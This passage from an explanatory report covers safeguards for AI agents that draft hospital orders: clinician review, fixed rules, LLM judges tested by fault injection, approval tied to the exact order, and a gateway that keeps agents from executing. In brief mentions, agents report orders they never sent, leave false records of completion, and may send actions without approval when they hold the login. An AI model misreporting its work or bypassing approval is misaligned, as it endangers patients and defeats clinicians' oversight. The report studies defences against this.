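A pharmacist or nurse may still stop a wrong order after a physician releases it, and not every wrong order causes injury. The calculation measures what the physician's signature adds, so the hospital has to estimate the effect of later checks separately. That estimate should be cautious, because the signature may make the pharmacist or nurse less suspicious.

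### Ways to make review more reliable

Showing approvers why the software proposed an order may not help them catch errors. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did not protect clinicians from incorrect recommendations. In the study of 46 physicians, resistance to wrong answers was much lower when the answers came with supporting citations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

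The software's explanation of why low potassium needs replacement will read just as well if the software has picked up last week's result, but the patient's own results let the physician check the dose. The same review cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is a reason to put those results beside the dose rather than behind a link. That evidence supports showing source data only indirectly, because the studies tested explanations and citations.

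A hospital could also ask physicians for their own answer before they see the draft, but that is not enough by itself. The 46 physicians answered each question unaided first, and many still abandoned a correct answer when the model offered a wrong one with support. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second. That supports using AI in either position but gives no strong reason to insist on one.

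The method becomes more useful if software compares the two answers. If a physician enters 20 milliequivalents of potassium and the draft has 40, the EHR can hold the order until the physician explains the difference, so catching the discrepancy doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. But the drafting software must not receive the physician's answer before it writes the draft. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the risk of a model repeating a clinician's view as though it were an independent analysis. The two doses would then match because the model had copied the physician's. Entering every dose twice would also take up most of the time that drafting saves, so this method suits a short list of dangerous drugs.

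Double checks by a second person are more familiar, and they work best when the reviewers don't influence each other. If two independent reviewers each catch 60% of errors, the number of wrong orders released in the example falls from 1.6 a day to 0.64. If the second reviewer sees the first signature, checks less carefully and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the number falls only to 1.28.

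Real cases show how easily checks lose their independence. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a woman whose medication list gave a dose of digoxin, a heart drug, without a unit. The order at her rehabilitation facility was for 625 micrograms when it should have been about 62. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose and didn't make the call to the physician that hospital policy required. The nurse then copied the dose into the administration record and gave it. PSQH describes another incident, in which pharmacy staff selected diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of Dilantin, which prevents seizures. A nurse noticed that the dispensing cabinet and the administration record didn't match, but believed the cabinet's display over a colleague's handwritten entry.

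These incidents can't show how often double checks succeed, because nobody writes up the errors that a second nurse corrects. They suggest that the second person should work out the dose from the patient's weight and results before seeing the first person's figure. That person also needs an easy way to act on a doubt. In San Francisco, the nurse's suspicion was right, but nobody nearby seemed free to listen. Seegert reports that Wachter calls for a culture in which anyone can halt the process without negative consequences.

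The most direct way for a hospital to learn its own catch rate is to mix a few deliberately wrong drafts into the queue and count how many the clinicians stop. If they stop 30 out of 50, the best estimate is 60%, and the true rate probably lies between about 46% and 74%. Narrowing that range much takes several hundred test drafts, so a small ward can't do it quickly. Seeing wrong drafts more often may also keep reviewers alert, but the experiments described here measured detection and didn't test planted errors as a way to improve it.

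Running such tests in a live queue is risky. A fake potassium order that a physician signs must not reach the pharmacy, and the software that blocks it could fail. Hospitals can avoid this danger by testing in a copy of the EHR with invented patients, but the staff would then know that they are in a test. Aviation offers a precedent for this kind of testing before launch. In *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), an interview with UCSF, Wachter described visiting Boeing, where pilots spent thousands of hours trying out a cockpit design while its engineers sat behind them and watched. A similar trial of the Septra ordering screen might have exposed the unit default, since a resident who corrected a weight-based dose would have encountered it.

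Reducing the number of decisions clinicians make may help as much as improving each one. PSNet recommends removing inconsequential alerts, tailoring the rest to the patient and interrupting clinicians only for severe risks. A programme in the US veterans' health system that followed these principles reduced alerts by a small but meaningful amount. For AI drafts, the equivalent is to stop the software from proposing low-value orders, so the approver has fewer to read.

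### Whether imperfect review is better than none

There is a strong case for keeping an imperfect reviewer. In the starting example, clinicians stop more than half of the four wrong orders, all of which would otherwise take effect. *For the record*, a review of AI in clinical documentation, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The 46 physicians who sometimes followed bad advice were still more accurate with the model than without it. Physicians also make mistakes when they write orders from scratch, so a hospital should compare drafting plus review with how its staff performed before, not with perfection. Wachter himself told UCSF that patients are far safer with computers than without them.

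These results apply best to errors that a reviewer can see. *For the record* warns that omissions are especially hard to find, because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. One example is the PhysicianBench failure in which an agent wrote about a treatment but never ordered it. A physician reviewing a queue of draft orders would not see that error, because the queue would contain no draft for the missing treatment.

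*AI Consilium* points out that physicians working with GPT-4, a model now long out of date, did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone, and the 2026 trial also found no automatic advantage for the team over the AI. These results cast doubt on the value of a human approver, but the diagnostic trials scored average performance on test cases, while an approver is there mainly to stop the occasional order that could kill someone. A reviewer who leaves the average unchanged can still be worth having if the few drafts they reject are the dangerous ones. To find out whether they are, a hospital has to look at which errors its reviewers miss.

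Review can also leave patients worse off than the arithmetic implies if the hospital removes other protections because a physician has signed the order. Suppose a pharmacy stops checking AI-drafted potassium orders once a physician has approved them. If the pharmacist used to catch half of the wrong orders that got past the physician, the number reaching the ward doubles from 0.8 to 1.6 a day.

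## Automatic checks before an order is released

Software can apply the same checks to every drafted order, at any hour and however long the queue. It can run them before a clinician sees the draft and send orders with obvious faults straight back to the drafting software, which saves reviewing time. It can also run them between the clinician's signature and the order's release, in case something has changed.

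Some of these checks are fixed rules that people write in advance. They always give the same result for the same order and data. Others use an AI judge, a second language model that reads the drafting agent's work and assesses whether it is safe.

### What fixed rules can check

Fixed rules suit questions that software can answer definitely from the record. For a potassium order, it can compare the patient identifier with the open chart, the dose and rate with a limit, and the drug code and unit with the hospital's list. It can also refuse the order if there is no recent potassium result.

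*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) gives examples of rules for an agent that writes to a record. One blocks any write that the user hasn't confirmed, another blocks any write that isn't linked to the right kind of patient entry, and a third requires an allergy check before a drug order. The agent also can't choose an order's priority itself.

Rules are particularly useful for checking patient identity, because language models can overlook a mismatch. In *Clinical Agents Don't Care*, researchers gave six models charts in which one visit carried another patient's header, a record number with one wrong digit, or the wrong age. GPT-4.1, now an old model, flagged 17.4% of the swapped headers and none of the wrong digits or ages. Software that compares two record numbers always catches a wrong digit. The review *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* recommends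 checking identifiers this way before an agent acts.

Checking that the patient identifier on an order matches the open chart doesn't help if the clinician opened the wrong chart, because the two will still match. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* describes a provider who ordered psychiatric drugs for a newborn after mistaking the baby's record, labelled "MC Jane Doe", for the mother's. A rule that compares the drug with the patient's age could have caught the mistake, but many hospitals lack a working one.

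Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, measured how much protection hospitals lose when they configure such rules. They used a test in which prescribers enter unsafe orders for invented patients and record any warnings they receive. Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, scored 94% with every alert switched on. Two of the paper's five authors work for the company that sells it. Across 358 hospitals using the same database, the average score was between 61% and 69%, depending on the year.

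In 2018, these hospitals' systems warned about roughly 80% of excessive doses and 81% of potentially fatal orders, but only 22% of drugs unsuitable for the patient's age. The choice of EHR vendor explained almost none of the variation. The data end in 2019 and scores have risen since, but a hospital can't assume that a rule in the product it bought is active on its wards. Clinicians already override most drug alerts, so switching on every alert wouldn't solve the problem.

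The hospital also has to decide what happens when a check can't run. Telepatia's software, which copies notes into patient records, rereads the patient's name from the record just before each write and blocks the write if the name doesn't match. However, Telepatia's *Patient Mismatch Guard* describes the check as "fail-open", so a missing name doesn't block the write. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which the agent's action is blocked if its AI checker is unavailable. For intravenous potassium, the stricter approach is safer as long as a clinician is told about the block at once and can order the drug directly.

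### What an AI judge adds

Many checks are hard to write as rules. In the radiology design, fixed rules confirm that a source exists, is current and belongs to the right patient. The AI checker then assesses whether the source supports the agent's statement, for example whether "new" should have been "unchanged", and whether the agent left out anything relevant. For a drug order, an AI checker could detect a reason in the patient's note to avoid the drug, even if no rule covers that reason.

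The best test of judges on clinical orders is Ghafouri's *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026). Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and made 416 copies with one deliberate error in each, a method called fault injection. Ghafouri then showed the correct and faulty versions separately to six open-weight models (models anyone can download).

The main score is the share of faulty runs a judge flagged minus the share of the matching correct runs it flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags every run scores 0.

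When judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they scored about 0 and flagged 56% of the correct runs. Most of the errors left the final answer unchanged. If an agent skips a laboratory check but reports the same order, a judge that reads only the report can't tell that run from one that included the check.

Showing the judges the requests that the agent sent to the record system helped, but they still flagged about 40% of correct runs. When they could also see the system's replies, false alarms fell to 7% and the score rose by 0.39. The judges could then compare what the agent reported with what the record contained. Also showing them the agent's reasoning brought no overall improvement and made them worse at spotting misreported values. A hospital that uses a judge should therefore give it the patient's data and needn't include the agent's reasoning.

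### Which errors the rules and the judges missed

Ghafouri also ran a rule-based checker on the same faulty runs. The last column of the table shows how often a majority of the judges flagged the error when they were given the full run, including the agent's reasoning.

| Error | What Ghafouri changed | Faulty runs | Caught by rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | A request used another patient's record number | 60 | 100% | 100% |
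| Wrong dose | The dose was ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | The number stayed the same but the unit changed | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Ignored result | The order, or lack of one, contradicted the laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped check | The agent ordered without looking up the required result | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | The agent cited a figure that contradicted the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
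| False completion | The agent reported an order it never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code | A valid code for a different drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The rules missed every wrong code because each was a real code in the right format. They also missed most unit changes, the kind of error behind the Septra overdose in San Francisco. The judges caught all of these errors but were weaker at catching ignored results and missing steps, both of which the rules caught every time.

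Together, the rules and the majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. For every error type except misreported values, either the rules or the judges caught every case, so the dozen or so errors that escaped both must all have been misreported values. Judges sometimes noticed a misreported value but still rated the run as safe. In a review of 40 wrongly reassuring verdicts, Ghafouri found nine in which the judge's explanation acknowledged the contradiction.

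The benchmark's grader caught 91% of the errors but passed all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check. A hospital couldn't use this grader on live orders because it needs the right answer in advance.

Extra judges were less useful than the rules. All six combined scored only about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge, because they tended to miss the same errors. Medical training didn't guarantee a better judge. The medically tuned model MedGemma missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges, including the general model of the same size, missed none.

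The 97% figure probably overstates how well the combination works. Each faulty run had only one error, and the tasks were short. Of the 34 correct runs with a drug order, 32 came from scripts rather than an agent. Ghafouri also selected only correct runs that the rules had already passed, so the rules could not raise a false alarm.

Real errors may also be subtler, and a slightly wrong diagnosis is much harder to recognise than a tenfold overdose. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI* tested small substitutions in patient profiles, such as "prediabetes" for "diabetes". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between human raters was 0.73 overall but only 0.30 on these substitutions. Agreement between the humans and an AI judge fell from 0.78 to 0.24.

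### Why most warnings could be false

Even a good judge can produce mostly false warnings if few orders are faulty. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of orders contained an error, only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. This estimate is consistent with the results for Gemma 3 27B, which caught 85% of errors and flagged about 2.6% of correct runs.

Suppose this judge checks 10,000 orders, of which 100 are faulty:

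- It flags 85 of the 100 faulty orders and misses 15.
- It also flags about 257 of the 9,900 correct orders.
- Of its 342 warnings, 85 are true, or about 25%.

In general, the share of true warnings is

sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p))

where *p* is the share of orders that are faulty, *s* is the share of faulty orders the judge catches, and *f* is the share of correct orders it flags. If 5% of orders are faulty, the same judge's warnings are true 63% of the time. The estimate is rough because a rate of 2.6% corresponds to only about five false alarms in 193 correct runs. Allowing for chance, the true share at 1% could be anywhere from about an eighth to a half.

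A more sensitive judge isn't necessarily better. The largest model, gpt-oss 120B, caught 96% of errors but flagged 14% of correct runs. If 1% of orders were faulty, only about one in 15 of the orders it flagged would actually be faulty.

*A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines more than 1,100 rules with a statistical model to check anticoagulant orders in South Korean hospitals. In the development data, 1.1% of 75,200 prescriptions were errors. When pharmacists later reviewed 466 new prescriptions at the same hospital, the system had flagged 88, of which 12 needed a pharmacist to intervene. It missed no errors, but 12 cases are too few to show that it rarely misses any.

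Some of the other 76 alerts were still useful. The pharmacists rated 76 of the 88 alerts as useful because they prompted a closer look at the patient's record or informed a decision. A warning can be worth reading even if the order turns out to be acceptable, provided the reader has time and expects to investigate.

If a hospital let the judge in the example block orders, it would hold up about 257 sound orders to stop 85 faulty ones. A hospital would usually do better to let well-tested rules block orders and send a judge's warnings to a pharmacist. This division of work has some support. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* cites a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which screening by a language model followed by a physician's review found more medication errors than either did alone.

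### Identical inputs, different orders

A check or signature applies only to the order examined. If an agent repeats the task afterwards, it may write a different order, even when nothing about the patient has changed.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two small models on 50 MedAgentBench tasks at two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. They ran each task five times with identical inputs for each model and setting, for a total of 1,000 runs. The table counts only tasks in which the agent placed an order at least once.

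| Model | Temperature | Tasks with an order | Orders differed between runs | Order missing from some runs | Code, value or dose differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.05 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 43 | 43 | 26 | 28 |

With Llama at the higher temperature, the orders differed between runs in all 43 tasks. In one task, the agent requested one gram of magnesium in one run and recorded an observation in another. In a different task, it filed the same blood pressure reading in three ways, one of which put the upper number under the code for the lower one.

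Some orders differed in the address the agent sent them to. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same test order to two of these addresses on a real record server, which accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench had returned a success message to the agent for both. The benchmark's pass-or-fail marking also hid much of the variation. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed even though their orders differed.

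These rates don't carry over to current commercial agents. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers had compressed them to run on a single consumer graphics card. They acknowledge that a leading model might show none of this behaviour. Orders varied between runs only on tasks that the agent failed at least once in five runs, so the results show that weak agents fail inconsistently but not whether capable agents vary their orders when they succeed. GPT-5.5's uneven results on PhysicianBench suggest that larger models vary too, although that test compared whether runs succeeded, not what the model ordered.

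A hospital can't rely on setting the temperature to zero to make an agent repeat itself exactly. On a server that handled one request at a time, the models gave identical text every time at zero. When other requests shared the server, as they would in a hospital, the text varied in four of 12 test conditions, though the changes were in wording rather than in an order.

### Attaching approval to the exact order

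The physician must approve the exact order that the software will send, not a task that the agent will run again. If a physician approves "replace potassium" and the agent then writes the order, the physician hasn't seen the dose. The agent should write the order once, and the software should save that draft, show it to the physician and send the saved version if the physician approves it.

Someone also has to prevent the agent from sending anything else. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives an example of this problem from software development. In the past, the person who approved a change to a program usually also held the login that put it into effect. An agent may now hold that login while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can go ahead without the approval. The paper proposes giving the login only to a small separate program, which compares the approval record with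 the pending action and refuses the action if they don't match.

The program can compare the approved order with the one the agent sends by computing a fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if any field changes. If the physician approved 20 milliequivalents and the agent sends 40, the fingerprints differ and the program stops the order. The fingerprint has to cover the patient, drug, dose, unit, route, rate and timing, since a change to any of them could be dangerous.

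Harmless differences can also change a fingerprint. In one example from Bellibatlu and colleagues, two referrals had the same code but spelled "orthopaedic" differently. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes software that puts the content into a standard form, shows that form to the approver and ties the approval to it. The approval works only once, so an agent that retries can't use it to order a second dose. It also becomes invalid if the target, a value or the relevant state of the record changes.

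As with the barcode scan in San Francisco, an exact match shows that the order is the one the physician signed, but that order could still be wrong.

### Checking the data again at release

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the reason for an approval still holds. Suppose a physician approves 20 millimoles of intravenous potassium at 8:00, when the patient's level is 3.3. Before the order is released, a 9:00 result shows 4.2. The fingerprint still matches, but the patient may no longer need the dose, and too much potassium can be dangerous. *Adverse drug events with hyperkalaemia during inpatient stays* describes a 70-year-old man whose level reached 7.7 after intravenous potassium and who developed a severe heart-rhythm disturbance.

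Whether a level of 4.2 should stop the order depends on the hospital's current policy. *Restrictive Potassium Supplementation Strategy in a General Intensive Care Unit* reports that a London hospital trust gave intravenous potassium to intensive-care patients with levels below 4.5 until July 2025, when it lowered the threshold to 3.6. A level of 4.2 would have justified the dose under the old guideline but not the new one. The software therefore needs the current version of the rule as well as the latest result. Clinicians at the trust could also choose a higher target for a patient, such as one at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, so the software needs any such target too.

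Just before release, the software should fetch the latest potassium level, kidney function and record of doses given, then run the rules again. If the order no longer passes, the software should hold it and show the physician the new result. It shouldn't silently recalculate the dose, because nobody would have approved the new order. It also shouldn't cancel the order automatically, since a damaged blood sample can give a falsely high potassium level.

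An AI judge's approval can also go out of date if conditions change before the approved action is carried out. *Approved Too Late* (2026) examines this problem in systems that adjust themselves. According to the paper, most work on AI safety checks covers whether an action is acceptable at the time of the check, not how long the approval stays valid. Fixed rules usually run much faster than a language model, so they are better suited to a final check just before release.

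A recheck is reliable only if the data it fetches is current. In Jeong and colleagues' pilot, the system sometimes retrieved outdated laboratory results, and the team had to revise its rules. The system also collected prescriptions only once an hour, which may suit a pharmacist's review but is too slow for a check at release. Software should compare when staff drew the blood, not when the results arrived, because a delay can make the result from the oldest sample arrive last.

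The check can also be too strict. Patients in intensive care have frequent blood tests, so some orders might never go out if every new result cancelled an approval. A more practical check would cancel the approval only when a new result changes what the rules allow, for example by crossing the potassium threshold.

A check at release can't catch changes that happen later. *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* describes a hospital alert system in which 60% of alerts appeared after the patient had received the drug, because the patient's condition had changed. The software needs to keep checking new results for as long as treatment continues.

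### A gateway that lets an agent propose but not write

The strongest way to stop an agent from bypassing these checks is to give it no means of carrying out an order. *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (Gerlach and Fischer, 2026) describes a prototype gateway between an AI agent and bedside devices. The agent can read measurements and alarms and propose certain changes, but the gateway has no function that sends a command to a device.

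For example, an agent might propose setting a ventilator's oxygen concentration to 45%. The gateway checks that the value is within the allowed range of 21% to 100% and that the device's data are valid and recent. If the proposal passes, the gateway records it as an accepted "dry run" that needs human approval and marks it as not executed.

Each proposal is tied to the device, the exact settings, the policy version and a fingerprint of the device's state, and it has an expiry time. When someone approves it, the gateway repeats the checks. In tests, the gateway rejected one proposal based on version 1 of a device's data after version 2 had arrived, and another because the data were more than five seconds old. An approver can't override either rejection.

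The gateway sent no commands to the simulated devices across 12 types of data request and seven attempts to use its tools. This result doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. Gerlach and Fischer also gave five language models 28 reading tasks three times each, and the models passed 414 of 420 attempts. In three of the six failures, a model wrote that no alarm was active but set the data field for an active alarm to "true". A program that read only that field would have received the wrong alarm status.

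Gerlach and Fischer tested the gateway without physical devices, a hospital network or clinicians, and they acknowledge that their tests don't prove that every possible use of the software is safe. The gateway can't check whether a sensor is accurate, whether a device is connected to the right patient or whether a proposed setting makes clinical sense. An agent could still mislead a clinician with a wrong summary. The prototype also didn't verify the identity of the person approving a proposal, and its guarantee applies only if nobody has tampered with the computer it runs on.

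A hospital could apply the same principle to its EHR by letting an agent create drafts while a separate program, which the agent can't control, releases them. That program would need write access, which the prototype lacks. In the prototype, even an approved proposal is only recorded in the gateway's log, so the tests can't show what would happen if only part of a real command reached the device.

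## Partial execution and why it is dangerous

Many treatment changes need several orders and several bedside actions. Staff and software may carry out only some of the orders, even when the hospital checks each one carefully before release.

Every multi-step change goes through partial execution, when some steps are done and others are not, because people and computers complete one step at a time. Partial execution becomes a problem when it lasts longer than the plan allows or the remaining steps never happen.

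### A switch from heparin to apixaban

Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes, is receiving heparin through a pump after an operation. The physician decides to change to apixaban, an anticoagulant tablet that patients take twice a day. The switch has about six steps:

1. The physician signs an order for apixaban, with the first dose due at 18:00.
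2. The pharmacist verifies the order and the pharmacy supplies the tablets.
3. The physician signs an order to stop the heparin once the patient has taken the first tablet.
4. The nurse gives the first tablet.
5. The nurse stops the pump.
6. The physician cancels the clotting tests that went with the heparin.

If each step independently went right 99% of the time, about 6% of these switches would still have at least one step missing.

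The fourth and fifth steps need to happen close together. According to Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for heparin, staff should stop the infusion immediately after giving the first dose of an oral anticoagulant other than warfarin. The apixaban label, FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, has a more general rule to start the tablets at the usual time of the old drug's next dose. A continuous infusion has no next dose, so the apixaban label alone doesn't give software a definite time to start the tablets.

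*Direct‐acting oral anticoagulants* (Sheppard, Levy and Patanwala, 2019) notes that drugs like apixaban reach their peak level within a few hours. Heparin wears off over a similar period once the pump stops, so one drug takes over from the other. At 18:01, the chart may show both drugs as active even though everything is going to plan. If the pump is still running at 22:00, the patient is in danger, but the list of active orders may look the same. Software therefore has to track how long the two drugs have overlapped, as well as whether they overlap.

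The right timing also depends on the drug. When a patient changes from heparin to warfarin, the heparin label calls for full heparin treatment to continue for several days, until blood tests show that the warfarin is working. A chart that lists heparin and an oral anticoagulant together can therefore be correct if the oral drug is warfarin but wrong if it is apixaban. Clinicians who learned to overlap heparin with warfarin may, out of habit, do the same with apixaban.

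### Forms of partial execution

The table shows five ways in which the switch could go wrong.

| Form | What happens | What the patient receives | What the EHR may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order lost after signature | The physician signs for apixaban, but the order never reaches the pharmacy | Heparin only, or nothing if the nurse stops the pump at 18:00 anyway | An active apixaban order |
| Stop without start | The nurse stops the pump, but nobody orders apixaban | Nothing | Heparin stopped, perhaps with a note about starting apixaban |
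| Start without stop | The patient takes apixaban while the pump keeps running | Both drugs | Both drugs active, or heparin already stopped |
| Duplicate | Software sends the apixaban order twice | Possibly a double dose of apixaban | Two orders that each look valid |
| False record of completion | A note describes the switch, but nobody created the orders | Heparin only, until someone stops it because of the note | A finished switch |

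Apart from duplicates, the danger depends on whether the patient has taken apixaban and whether the pump is running. With only the pump, the patient is on the old treatment, and with only apixaban, they are on the new one. With both, the patient has two anticoagulants, and with neither, they have none.

The EHR can be wrong about both whether the patient has started taking apixaban and whether the heparin has stopped. An active apixaban order doesn't prove that the patient has taken a tablet, and ending the heparin order doesn't stop a pump that isn't linked to the EHR.

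A false record of completion may do no harm at first, because the patient stays on heparin. But the next physician may stop the heparin pump after reading that the patient has switched to apixaban. Agents in PhysicianBench often made false records of this kind.

### Why approval of the plan is not enough

The argument for treating partial execution as a separate hazard has three premises:

1. A half-finished change can be more dangerous than both the old treatment and the new one.
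2. Nobody chose the half-finished state, so nobody has judged whether it is safe.
3. The screen may hide it, so it can last for a long time.

If all three are true, a physician's approval of the plan isn't enough to protect the patient while staff or software carry it out. The hospital also needs a way to detect and resolve unfinished changes.

For anticoagulants, there is good evidence for the first premise. The FDA label for apixaban carries a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, that stopping the drug early raises the risk of clots. It also lists heparin among the drugs that increase the risk of bleeding when taken with apixaban. Apixaban's effect lasts at least 24 hours after the last dose, so a nurse who finds the heparin pump still running can stop it but can't quickly remove the apixaban. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that ISMP has warned of both duplicate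 therapy and accidental stoppage with anticoagulants.

Ann Midson, a 75-year-old woman with incurable cancer, was taking dalteparin, an injected relative of heparin, when she entered hospital in England. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic medication systems risk patient safety if not implemented properly* reports that the hospital stopped dalteparin on its own system and prescribed apixaban instead. But her local pharmacy still supplied dalteparin, and she took both drugs at home. The error was discovered 15 days after she left hospital, according to *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration systems and safe discharge*, a report by HSIB, then England's healthcare safety investigator.

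In the other case, a man went without apixaban for a procedure to remove fluid from around his lung. According to a law firm's account, Boyes Turner's *HSSIB investigation highlights patient safety risks anticoagulant medication errors*, a doctor noted on the prescribing system that the apixaban should restart that evening, but nobody restarted it. The following day a nurse noticed signs of a stroke, and the man died two days later. *Learning prompts for hospitals to improve anticoagulation medication safety*, from HSIB's successor, HSSIB, lists prompts to restart the drug among the factors. It also lists the time he had spent without the drug before the procedure, so the missed restart may not have been the only cause of the stroke.

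The first premise doesn't hold for every change. If the apixaban order gets lost and the pump keeps running, the patient stays on the old treatment and the harm is usually only a delay. Hospitals therefore need to work out, for each type of change, which half-finished states are dangerous.

Neither the physician's approval nor the pharmacist's covers a switch that is only partly carried out. The physician approves apixaban in place of heparin, and the pharmacist checks that the apixaban dose is right. Both decisions can be correct, and the released order can match the signed one exactly, without anyone having considered what happens if the heparin isn't stopped and the patient spends a night on both drugs. A physician who plans a switch does accept a brief overlap or gap, but only for as long as the plan requires.

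The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, is a well-documented example of all three premises. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed investigation of its accidents in 1993. The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. Both modes were safe when all the settings matched.

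In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to the code for electrons. The machine was still adjusting its magnets, which took about eight seconds, and the software applied only part of the edit. It positioned the equipment for electrons, with no target in the beam's path, but kept the beam at X-ray strength. The screen showed the corrected prescription. When the machine paused with the error "Malfunction 54", the display indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so the operator resumed treatment. The patient later died from the overdose, as did a second patient at the same hospital after the same sequence in April.

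Leveson and Turner also found that the older Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but its separate hardware safety circuits had prevented overdoses. The Therac-25's designers removed those circuits and relied on software. An EHR is very different from a radiation machine, but it can have the same weakness if the only evidence that a change is complete comes from the software that made the change.

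### Whether wards already cope with unfinished changes

Nurses, pharmacists and physicians deal with unfinished orders every day. A drug arrives late, a patient is away for a scan, or a new order waits until the next ward round. Staff keep track of these orders by keeping lists, asking each other and looking at the patient, so one could argue that partial execution is a normal part of hospital work and needs no special safeguards.

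Sheppard and colleagues offer some support for this view. In a 38-day audit at their own institution, they found 14 cases in which patients received heparin or a related drug together with one of the newer oral anticoagulants. Nurses or pharmacists usually noticed the combination within a few doses, and no patient came to harm.

That record is less reassuring than it seems. The errors occurred about once every three days, and staff usually caught them only after the patient had received both drugs. With only 14 cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about one in five. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care (2021) singled out the same combination as a particular concern in its analysis of anticoagulant incidents, and cited anecdotal reports that people had failed to recognise which drugs belonged to the newer group.

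Records and bedside equipment can also disagree. *Impact of Computerized Order Entry to Pharmacy Interface on Order-Infusion Pump Discrepancies* (Russell, Triscari and colleagues, 2015) compared orders with infusion pumps in a children's intensive care unit in the American Midwest. One observer read the pumps while another read the orders. In 2007, heparin orders and pumps disagreed in 30 of 65 checks. Of these, 16 had an order but no infusion, and 14 had an infusion but no order.

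By 2010, the hospital had linked its ordering and pharmacy systems, and the heparin figure had fallen to 4 of 41. The figure for all infused drugs fell from 72 of 296 checks to 54 of 303, a drop too small to rule out chance. Infusions without an order had almost disappeared, but orders without an infusion had become more common.

Many of these mismatches had harmless explanations. Russell and colleagues suspect that the infusions without orders came largely from urgent verbal requests that nobody had yet entered. They attribute many of the orders without infusions to anaesthetists, who had begun entering orders the day before surgery. The study didn't measure harm to patients. Its results support the view that wards can work with many unfinished orders, but they also mean that if every mismatch triggered an alarm, many alarms would be false.

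Staff cope best with a partly completed change when one person can see all of it. A nurse who gives the apixaban tablet may be standing next to the heparin pump and able to see whether it is still running. Ann Midson was at home without a nurse, and her pharmacy didn't know what the hospital had stopped. AI agents could create a similar gap inside the hospital. A physician who enters all the orders for a switch knows which ones remain, but if an agent enters them and fails halfway, perhaps nobody knows what is left to do.

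### The unknown queue

The largest documented case of lost orders comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans. In October 2020, its medical centre in Spokane, Washington, began using a new EHR from Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) describes what followed in *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022).

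When VA clinicians ordered a scan or an appointment, they chose a location from a drop-down list. The list included locations that Cerner hadn't matched to that type of order. If a clinician chose one of them, the EHR accepted the signature and indicated that the order had gone through. Instead of delivering it, the EHR sent the order to a holding list called the unknown queue, which hospital staff didn't know about and couldn't open.

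A radiology technician reported lost orders four days after the launch, because patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. The next day, Cerner's staff found more than 2,000 lost orders. By June 2021, the total had passed 11,000, including 8,531 radiology requests and 2,512 for other services.

VA clinicians reviewed 1,286 of the cases and identified 149 in which the delay had harmed a patient. They classed two as major harm, 52 as moderate and 95 as minor. Minor harm involved no injury, extended hospital stay or increase in the level of care. In one of the major cases, a psychiatrist ordered a four-week follow-up for a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk. The order went to the unknown queue and nobody made the appointment. Six weeks after the first visit, the veteran called a crisis line with a plan to use a razor and was admitted to a psychiatric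 unit.

The VA's deputy secretary disputed parts of the report, arguing that the radiology requests shouldn't have been counted because they weren't unfilled orders. Some radiology staff could find those requests in a separate list, so 11,000 probably overstates how many patients missed care. VA OIG replied that staff still had to deal with each request.

The deputy secretary also blamed most unfilled orders on human error, such as wrong data entry. But the VA's older EHR warned clinicians about an invalid order and wouldn't let them sign it, while in the newer system the same error led to a lost order.

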